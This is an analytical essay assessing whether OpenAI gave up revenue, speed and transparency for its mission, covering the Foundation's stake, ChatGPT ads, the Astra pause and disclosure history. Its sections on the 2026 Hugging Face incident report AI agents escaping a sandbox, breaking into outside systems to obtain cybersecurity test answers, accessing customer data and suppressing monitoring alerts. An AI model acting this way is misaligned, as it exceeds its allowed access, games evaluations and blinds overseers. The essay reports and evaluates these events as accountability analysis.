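The Foundation's new claim is worth far more than the old one if OpenAI becomes only one of the world's largest companies, but far less if OpenAI comes to own a large part of the world's wealth, which is the danger the caps were meant to guard against. The warrant would help only in the last row, because it requires a tenfold rise from the recapitalisation value of about $500 billion, to at least $5 trillion. To match the old claim there, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share of the company from 26% to 80%.

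The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. A commenter on the critical essay *OpenAI moves to complete potentially the largest theft* replied that the Foundation might now have a smaller share of a larger pie, because the company can expand faster without the caps. The same commenter suggested that the trigger was set at tenfold because Microsoft's stake was already worth nearly ten times its investment, so another tenfold rise would take it to about 100 times, roughly where the old cap would have taken effect. If that is right, OpenAI designed the warrant as a partial replacement for the cap, though the size of the replacement would still be unknown.

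Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, makes a good argument about timing in *Built to benefit everyone*, where he wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the profit caps, it might have waited decades for money that came too late to affect how AGI turned out. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, which is tiny compared with its new wealth but more than it could have paid from the cash it had at the start of the year.

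Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour speed over caution in decisions about model releases. The concern is fair, though a payout that depends on the share price in 2040 gives the Foundation little reason to hurry any single release. The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a more immediate interest in growth.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman said at Harvard in May 2024 that he thought of advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning $1 billion a year at an annualized rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

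The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026) contrasts Altman's remark with OpenAI's later ad business. The three years in which ChatGPT carried no ads are more useful for the sacrifice test, because OpenAI gave up some revenue in that time. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users in late 2024 and more than a billion in August 2026. If ads had earned as much per user in 2024 as they did in the summer or autumn of 2026, they would have brought in roughly $300 million to $600 million a year, or 8% to 16% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue.

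That is a significant amount of money, but a commercial firm might well have waited too. Internet companies often build an audience before they sell access to it. Google's founders criticised advertising-funded search engines in a 1998 paper and were selling ads two years later. OpenAI's restraint likewise ended once its audience was large, so it is weak evidence of commitment. An earlier restraint was even briefer. In 2019 OpenAI hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI, but by 2020 it was building a product to sell.

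It is debatable whether ads were a last resort. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, so it had other ways to earn money. But its operating loss more than doubled, and investors would not cover such losses forever. OpenAI now describes advertising as "one pillar" of a diversified business, alongside subscriptions and sales to companies, which suggests that it sees ads as a permanent source of income.

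OpenAI defends ads by saying they help keep a free version of ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. This is a cross-subsidy argument, as in microfinance, and it could be true. But OpenAI offered a free version without ads for three years, and a commercial firm would also want one, to attract future subscribers and now to sell advertising. The argument would have better support if free users received something they would otherwise have gone without, such as stronger models or higher limits, and if the cost of providing it used up a good part of the advertising income.

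OpenAI set limits on the ads when it announced them in January 2026. It said that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The limit on health probably costs OpenAI the most revenue, since drug companies and clinics pay well to reach people asking about symptoms. But a chatbot would lose users if they suspected that advertisers could buy its answers, so a commercial firm has reasons to adopt similar rules. The limits will be better evidence that OpenAI is willing to give up revenue if it keeps them when relaxing them would clearly make money. The pressure to relax them is modest for now, because even after Cyber Monday ads made up only about 6% of annualised revenue. That total was about $50 billion, according to a related item in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation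 Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

### Products that OpenAI withheld or withdrew

The closest thing to a clean test is a product that OpenAI could have sold and that rivals did sell. In March 2024, for example, OpenAI demonstrated Voice Engine, software that can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company let a small group of partners use it but held back a general release, citing the risk of impersonation in an election year. The start-up ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning to the public, so there were paying customers.

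However, a scandal over faked voices would have damaged OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of users, far more than a small specialist like ElevenLabs. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a faked version of President Biden's voice, and in February US regulators ruled that such calls were illegal. The revenue at stake was probably modest too, since even a voice business earning $100 million a year would have added less than 3% to OpenAI's 2024 revenue. Voice Engine is therefore some evidence that OpenAI will give up sales for safety, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a main product were at stake.

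In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its main product. Within days it restored the previous version because the new one flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. People who tried the update before its release had liked it, so withdrawing it may have meant giving up some extra use of ChatGPT. But users were publicly mocking the flattery and going back to the earlier version cost little, so a commercial firm would very likely have done the same.

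Neither case involves a large sum. The evidence would be much stronger if safety concerns led OpenAI to withdraw a product with substantial sales while competitors kept selling an equivalent and no regulator had intervened. The Safety and Security Committee can force such a decision by halting a release. If it does, an assessor should ask how much OpenAI expected the model to earn.

### The promise about the share price

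In an interview that Vanity Fair published on 5 October 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would put its mission first even after it sells shares to the public. Asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the stock fell, he answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He added that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

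Nobody has yet been able to test this promise, because OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. It was also easy to make. Altman said in the same interview that he believes the mission and strong returns are compatible and that patient investors will be happy over time. Many chief executives with no charitable mission also ask shareholders to ignore quarterly results, promising larger profits later. Altman went further by saying that the mission would come first if it and returns were ever in tension.

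The promise could still have some effect. Altman said OpenAI would remind prospective shareholders that the mission comes first. If it puts that warning in its S-1, shareholders will find it harder to complain later. The 2023 agreement gave earlier investors a similar warning, that they might never see a profit. The Foundation's voting rights also protect directors from the takeover bids that drive amoral drift. Employees are a bigger risk, because a long fall in the share price would shrink the value of their stock, and in November 2023 they showed they could overturn a board decision by threatening to leave.

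Slower growth alone will not show that Altman has kept his word. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A company that misses its own targets has not chosen to grow more slowly. For the slowdown to count as a sacrifice, OpenAI would have to identify specific sales it turned down and show that it expected to lose money by turning them down.

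## Check whether OpenAI gave up speed

A company can also give up speed for its mission. If it holds a model back to make it safer while competitors release theirs, it may lose customers, staff and influence over how AGI turns out. As with revenue, a delay is evidence of commitment only if a purely profit-seeking firm would have released the model sooner. But financial accounts don't record delays, and OpenAI rarely says when it could have released a model.

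### How to measure a delay

How much OpenAI gave up by delaying depends on how long the delay lasted, whether the company chose it, whether rivals gained from it and whether development continued during it.

The length of a delay runs from the day OpenAI could have gone ahead to the day it did. Launches also slip because of bugs or a shortage of computers, so only time that the company added for safety counts. A delay is voluntary if no regulator, court or angry customer would have forced it. Rivals gain if they use the delay to release something comparable or to catch up in research.

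Continued development is the easiest of these to overlook. A company might postpone a launch by two months and spend those months training its next model. It loses two months of sales, but the next model arrives on schedule, so it loses almost no speed. It would lose more speed if it also stopped the training, unless its researchers used the wait to find improvements that shorten the work later.

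A recent delay at Anthropic shows how much the measures can differ. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

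The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which probably explains some of the difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the delay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown.

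Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, because a company can give up a lot by delaying and still do little for the world. The sacrifice test is about what the company gives up, which can be more than the length of the delay suggests. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

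### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI's first well-known delay came before it had anything to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI delayed GPT-2 voluntarily, but it gave up little by waiting. There was no market for such models in 2019, OpenAI kept developing larger ones, and the decision brought it a great deal of publicity. Two graduate students released their own model of the same size in August, so the delay did not keep the technology out of circulation for the full nine months. The delay is evidence that OpenAI's researchers took misuse seriously when doing so required little sacrifice.

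GPT-4 is a better example. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, then spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. By the end of that period, ChatGPT was already a huge success with a weaker model, so OpenAI was holding back a product that people would have paid for.

But the delay was only partial, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4 in February 2023, five weeks before the official release. Some of the work done during the delay made the model more useful as well as safer, and any software company tests a major product before selling it. Rivals don't seem to have gained much, since none released a model as capable in those months. A commercial firm might have waited three months rather than six, which would make OpenAI's sacrifice real but modest.

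### The computing power promised to the superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a promise to give up speed, because OpenAI could not use the same computers to build more capable models.

The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

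OpenAI does not appear to have kept even that promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

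Alignment research continued after the team ended, because OpenAI moved the team's work into other research groups. Still, this is stronger evidence of drift than the lack of a sacrifice usually is, because OpenAI had said in advance what it would give up and that the mission required it, then reportedly declined to give it up while the business was growing quickly.

### Testing in days instead of months

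The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting only days to check some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

OpenAI has an explanation other than drift. Its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to develop and release, states that OpenAI can now improve models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that keep pace. If each model differs only slightly from the last, a week of automated checks might catch as much as months of manual ones did in 2022.

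That argument works for dangers that OpenAI already knows how to test for, but less well for unfamiliar ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The tests also grew shorter as competition grew stronger, which suggests commercial pressure, but better automation would shorten them too, so the number of days doesn't show which was the cause. Records of how often OpenAI found a serious problem only after release would be more informative.

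### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. This applies to models that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

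A sensible argument for the clause is that when anyone can get dangerous help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's restrictions may burden honest users and prevent little harm.

The objection is that the clause lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI has to be. If a competitor had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still be the more protective of the two. Only the condition about overall risk would stop it, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Two unprotected models may also be worse than one, because criminals can use whichever is better at a given task.

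Under the sacrifice test, the clause counts against OpenAI only slightly. It allows OpenAI to give up caution when caution would require the greatest sacrifice, and OpenAI could have promised to keep its safeguards regardless. But the clause doesn't show that OpenAI has actually given up caution. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra, the most dangerous model it had built by then, and did not invoke the clause when it explained them.

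### Delays that the Safety and Security Committee requested

Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Kolter said the committee's requests for more information had delayed a release on many other occasions. Kolter also said the company did not push back, according to Not For Private Gain, which found the testimony in the trial transcript.

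This is the best evidence that the nonprofit's power over releases works in practice. The committee got its way at least twice. A firm without such a committee might have released those models sooner.

OpenAI has not said which models were involved, when the committee intervened or how long the delays lasted, so we don't know how much speed it gave up. The lack of resistance could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that each delay lasted a few days and nobody minded. A documented case in which managers objected, explained what the company would lose by delaying and then complied would be much stronger evidence.

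### The weeks before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing experimental models. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customers' datasets.

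Not For Private Gain's chronology, drawn largely from OpenAI's own reports, shows that OpenAI had warnings. The first it lists came in May, when a team noticed that supposedly separate agents were communicating but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

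If OpenAI had stopped on 27 June, it would probably have lost a few weeks of testing on models that were not yet for sale. That loss is small, so the decision to continue looks bad. But the decision is also a poor example of OpenAI choosing speed over its mission, because the attack hurt the company far more than a pause would have. A firm seeking only profit would also have stopped if it had understood the danger, which the staff involved apparently did not.

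The decisions are better evidence of a habit, since OpenAI's default was to carry on when the signs were unclear. This fits the older idea of drift as slow and unintended, and such a habit could develop in a company whose leaders sincerely believe that safety comes first.

Monitoring is a more direct trade-off between speed and safety. OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on these evaluations. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors far more, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work being monitored. (This is separate from the 20% it promised the superalignment team, which was for research.) Leaving the evaluations unmonitored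 therefore saved computing power, but no published evidence establishes that OpenAI did so for that reason.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. The comparison makes OpenAI look less reckless, but it doesn't support the claim that OpenAI's mission makes it more careful than its competitors.

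### The Astra pause

OpenAI slowed down partly because of the incident and partly because it concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

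| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the incident in July | Paused some uses of its most advanced models in research, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold, along with many Astra workloads |
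| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release; some small experimental runs were still on hold |
| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days |

If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI disclosed the incident, it lasted about five and a half weeks, nearly as long as the minimum delay Anthropic later announced. However, OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI did not need to finish it before selling the first version, which went on sale less than four weeks after the company first suspected it was Critical.

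Development also continued during the pause, since OpenAI carried on with smaller training runs and some work on Astra already met the new rules. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is plausible, but it did not estimate how much later Astra arrived as a result. The monitoring may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. If every 100 units of computing need another 20 for monitoring, a fixed stock of computers can do about 17% less of the monitored work for as long as the rule applies.

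The first two weeks of the pause are weak evidence of commitment, because any company whose software had just attacked another business would have stopped to secure its systems, if only to reassure customers and limit its legal liability. The longer hold on the largest run was more clearly voluntary and is better evidence, because OpenAI kept it in place after the emergency to gather more proof that its models were behaving as intended.

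OpenAI was also following its own rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that rule and its leaders make the final decisions under it, so following it still counts as a choice. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish under it. But OpenAI published a separate, narrower policy for that purpose in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that it omits the duty to stop development.

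It is less clear that OpenAI did everything the rule required. For a model with Critical cyber capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not done so by August, and it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could reply that it specified the safeguards when it listed those controls on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Not For Private Gain answers that OpenAI was improvising standards it should have written in advance. Either way, a partial pause slowed OpenAI less than a complete halt would have.

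The time produced results. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. But in early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That was about five weeks after it restarted the largest run, so OpenAI had resumed before finding all the gaps in its monitoring.

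The Astra pause is OpenAI's largest recorded sacrifice of speed. It probably delayed research by weeks rather than months, and a purely commercial firm would have accepted some of that delay.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed protections from them while experimenting, and kept testing despite evidence that it could not contain them. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

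OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident and to its stronger safeguards. Pusateri addressed whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors and what it has done since July, but not Bonta's claim that OpenAI put speed first before then.

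The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Neither is charity law, and the title page does not cite the restructuring agreements or SB 53. Bonta could therefore win or lose without any court deciding whether OpenAI had departed from its mission. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, separately accuses OpenAI of violating SB 53 by failing to publish risk ratings its own policy requires, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

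The allegations are unproven, and Bonta, as a party to the case, is not neutral. But the lawsuit could bring out internal messages in which managers weighed a pause against a launch date. Those would be the most useful evidence for the sacrifice test, and much more revealing than the dates alone. The case also changes how to read any pause from November 2026 on, because Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. Even a company that cared only about money would then have more reason to slow down.

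### Whether anything could trigger the stop-and-assist clause

Under the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI would stop competing and help a rival finish first, which is a far larger sacrifice than any pause. A company seeking only profit would not do this without being paid, so honouring the clause would pass the sacrifice test more convincingly than anything OpenAI has done.

OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies and would work out the details case by case. At least one rival may already meet the Charter's typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. When reporters asked in September whether Astra might mark AGI's arrival, Greg Brockman answered, "I think it might be about this model", as quoted in Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says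 as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If OpenAI is that close and the leading companies are only months apart, Anthropic very probably has a better-than-even chance within two years. Anthropic's voluntary delay is also what one would expect from a safety-conscious project.

The harder condition is that the rival must get there "before we do". If Astra is AGI, OpenAI got there first, and no competitor can now trigger the clause. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers this likely. If Astra falls short, OpenAI can still argue that nobody is clearly ahead. Suppose it gave both Anthropic and itself a 70% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic would pass the better-than-even test, but OpenAI could reasonably deny that Anthropic was going to be first. The clause would clearly apply only if OpenAI rated its own chances much lower,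 for example at 20%. Few chief executives conclude that their own company is so far behind, especially while preparing to sell its shares.

A company that far behind would also have less to lose by stopping. It would still lose a lot, because OpenAI doesn't have to win the race to keep selling its products.

There are practical obstacles too. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to compete. OpenAI's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests unless they treat the decision as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not said whether the decision would count as one.

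So the clause could apply, but only if OpenAI recognised, against its own interest, that the clause's conditions had been met. OpenAI has not broken its promise by never stopping to help a rival, but it deserves little credit for a promise that has not yet been tested. It could make the commitment more meaningful by saying in advance what evidence would trigger it, who would decide and what help it would give. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain its preparations, and noted in September that the company had given little indication of how it now regards the clause.

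### The November 2026 proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

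The proposal was only partly a response to Anthropic. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had called in *An Alien Mind* for international coordination. Eight days later, Altman asked for government help arranging a slowdown treaty with China.

It is still an offer to slow down if others do, and a company that cared only about profit might make the same offer. In an invented example, two companies each expect to earn $85 billion if both race, after the cost of accidents and lawsuits, and $90 billion if both slow down. A company that slows down alone earns $40 billion, because its rival takes its customers. Each would gain $5 billion from a joint limit and lose $45 billion by slowing down alone, so both would propose limits but wouldn't slow down without an agreement.

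The proposal may still be sincere. If pausing alone would mainly let other laboratories overtake OpenAI, a shared limit may serve humanity better, and someone devoted to OpenAI's mission could prefer it for that reason. But both motives lead to the same proposal, so making it is not evidence of sacrifice.

The 2026 proposal also requires less of OpenAI than the Charter does. Both documents address the risk of a race that leaves no time for safety. In 2018 OpenAI promised to give way to a responsible rival without asking for anything in return, while under the 2026 proposal every laboratory would have to accept the limits together. OpenAI could test its own commitment by observing the first limit whether or not anyone else signed, and holding back a training run until it had met the conditions.

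## Check how each change was disclosed and justified

An organisation that changes its methods to serve the same goal can usually explain the change to the people who rely on it. If its leaders hide a change, or give one reason in public and another in private, they may have doubted that the real reason would persuade anyone. Secrecy is weaker evidence of drift than a refusal to give up revenue or speed, because people also keep quiet out of caution or carelessness. But it affects how much an assessor can trust OpenAI's other statements.

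### How to build the record

For each change, the assessor should write down when OpenAI decided on it, when the public learned of it and from whom, what reason OpenAI gave in public, and what reason its leaders recorded in private at the time. The assessor can then rank the disclosure by whether OpenAI announced the change before it took effect, announced it as it took effect, or acknowledged it only after outsiders found out.

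Evidence of private reasons should come from documents written at the time, and court exhibits are safer than either side's quotations from them. In one filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in September 2017 that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. The call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) show that in the same sentence he asked how to turn the nonprofit into a "B-corp or C-corp" (a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company).

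OpenAI's copies need checking too. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, noticed that one of Sutskever's 2017 emails has "given the non-solicit agreement" in the court exhibit but "even the non-solicit agreement" on OpenAI's website. The difference is probably a copying error, but it changes the meaning.

| Change | Decided | Disclosed | Public reason | Private reason at the time | Rank |
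|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing less research | Expected by January 2016 | April 2018, by OpenAI | Safety and security | Safety; early openness helped hiring | Before the change |
| Capped-profit company | Founders favoured a for-profit from July 2017 | March 2019, by OpenAI | Need for capital | Need for capital | At the time |
| Profit cap that rises 20% a year | By 2023 | 2023, by journalists | None | Unknown | After outsiders found out |
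| End of public access to governing documents | 2022 | January 2024, by journalists | Industry practice | Unknown | After outsiders found out |
| Non-disparagement terms for departing staff | By April 2023 | May 2024, by journalists | None | Unknown | After outsiders found out |
| End of the ban on military use | By 10 January 2024 | 12 January 2024, by journalists | Clearer rules | Unknown | After outsiders found out |
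| Plan to end nonprofit control | In preparation by September 2024 | September 2024, by journalists; December 2024, by OpenAI | Need for capital | Unknown, but funding terms called for a conversion | Before the change |
| Decision to keep nonprofit control | By May 2025 | May 2025, by OpenAI | Talks with civic leaders and attorneys general | Unknown | At the time |
| Microsoft's rights extended to AGI | By October 2025 | October 2025, by both companies | New partnership terms | Unknown | At the time |

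OpenAI explained the large changes to its structure. Journalists revealed four less visible changes, two of which limited what outsiders could learn about OpenAI. The proportion revealed by journalists means little, because most of these cases are in the table because critics complained about them, and the table can't include changes that nobody discovered.

### What the founders expected about openness

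In June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote to Musk that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to keep back. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever responded to *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog post about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so fast that nobody has time to react. In the email thread, which Internal Tech Emails has published, he accepted that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied, "Yup."

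OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post answering Musk's lawsuit, but ended the sentence there with an ellipsis. In the original, Sutskever went on to write that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI released copies of the emails with the post, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes the missing words.

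In OpenAI's favor, the email shows that its leaders had a safety reason for secrecy two years before the Charter and four years before they built a product, so they did not invent it to protect sales. But it also shows that the chief scientist saw full openness as temporary and useful for hiring, while researchers were choosing OpenAI partly because it was open. Later in 2016, OpenAI told the IRS that regularly sharing its research was central to its mission.

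OpenAI warned the public in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, ten months before it held back GPT-2. Its reasons had changed by March 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size and training method from the model's technical report, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Sutskever told The Verge that month that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly.

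Sutskever had expected since 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, though a reader of that interview would think it had changed its mind. Both could be true if by 2023 he thought that even the early openness was a mistake. The appeal to competition is new, since Sutskever did not mention it in his 2016 email and OpenAI left it out of the Charter's prediction. OpenAI deserves credit for stating this reason openly, but it still has to reconcile it with its early promise not to keep information private for private benefit.

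### The move to a for-profit company

OpenAI's leaders favoured a for-profit company long before the public heard of one. In an email to Musk on 21 July 2017, Brockman outlined a path in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit doing AI research and hardware from 2018, and eventually turn into a government project (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). In September, Musk set up a public benefit corporation to serve as the for-profit.

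The talks collapsed that month because Musk wanted majority ownership and full control. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Brockman and Sutskever telling Musk it was a bad idea to create a structure where he could become a dictator. Musk called their email the final straw and told them to leave or carry on as a nonprofit. In a reply that became public through the lawsuit, Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

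On 6 November, Brockman wrote in his private journal that he and another founder "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers, who obtained the journal for *Musk v. Altman*, presented these lines as evidence that the founders were hiding their plans from Musk.

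OpenAI gives a different context. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever, through his adviser Shivon Zilis, to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time and signing an agreement not to recruit colleagues if they left. They never accepted. OpenAI says Brockman was explaining why they could not honestly agree to those terms.

The longer extract supports OpenAI here, because it shows Brockman rejecting a false statement rather than planning one. In the same entry he ranked three options: a benefit corporation with suitable controls, a nonprofit with plenty of funding, and leaving to start something else. Less favorably for OpenAI, he also expected that Musk could "correctly" complain that they "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that the founders' preference was no secret from Musk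 or his staff. If the founders kept anything from him, it apparently wasn't for long, since OpenAI also reports that by mid-January 2018 Musk was backing a plan to raise $10 billion by selling digital tokens, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary.

OpenAI's disclosures to everyone else matter more for judging drift. In February 2018 it announced that Musk was leaving the board to avoid a possible future conflict with Tesla's work on AI, and it named several new donors. It did not mention the failed negotiations over a for-profit or the new fundraising structure that it later said it was already working on. OpenAI may have told the donors privately. If it did not, they gave money to a nonprofit without knowing that its leaders were looking beyond that structure.

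OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, nearly 20 months after Brockman's email. The announcement explained the company's structure in some detail and gave the need for capital as the reason. Sutskever had given the same reason privately in July 2017, when he wrote that computers and staff would "ultimately require large amounts of capital". This match is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favor in the disclosure record. The same journal includes passages about money, which bear on personal gain, but OpenAI clearly didn't make up the need for capital when it wrote the announcement.

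### Changes that journalists found

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI capped the profit it allocated to investors and employees. If press reports that year were right, his statement was accurate but omitted that the cap would rise 20% a year, which could have made it almost irrelevant within two decades. Private companies usually keep investors' terms confidential, but few present those terms to lawmakers as a safeguard for the public.

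OpenAI also stopped releasing documents that would have helped outsiders check such claims. From its early years it had told the tax authorities that anyone could ask to see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When Wired asked for them, OpenAI provided only a limited financial statement. Wired reported in January 2024 that a spokesperson said OpenAI had followed industry standards since 2022 by not distributing further internal documents. Most of that industry is ordinary companies, so its standards are a poor reason for a charity to withdraw a promise to the public.

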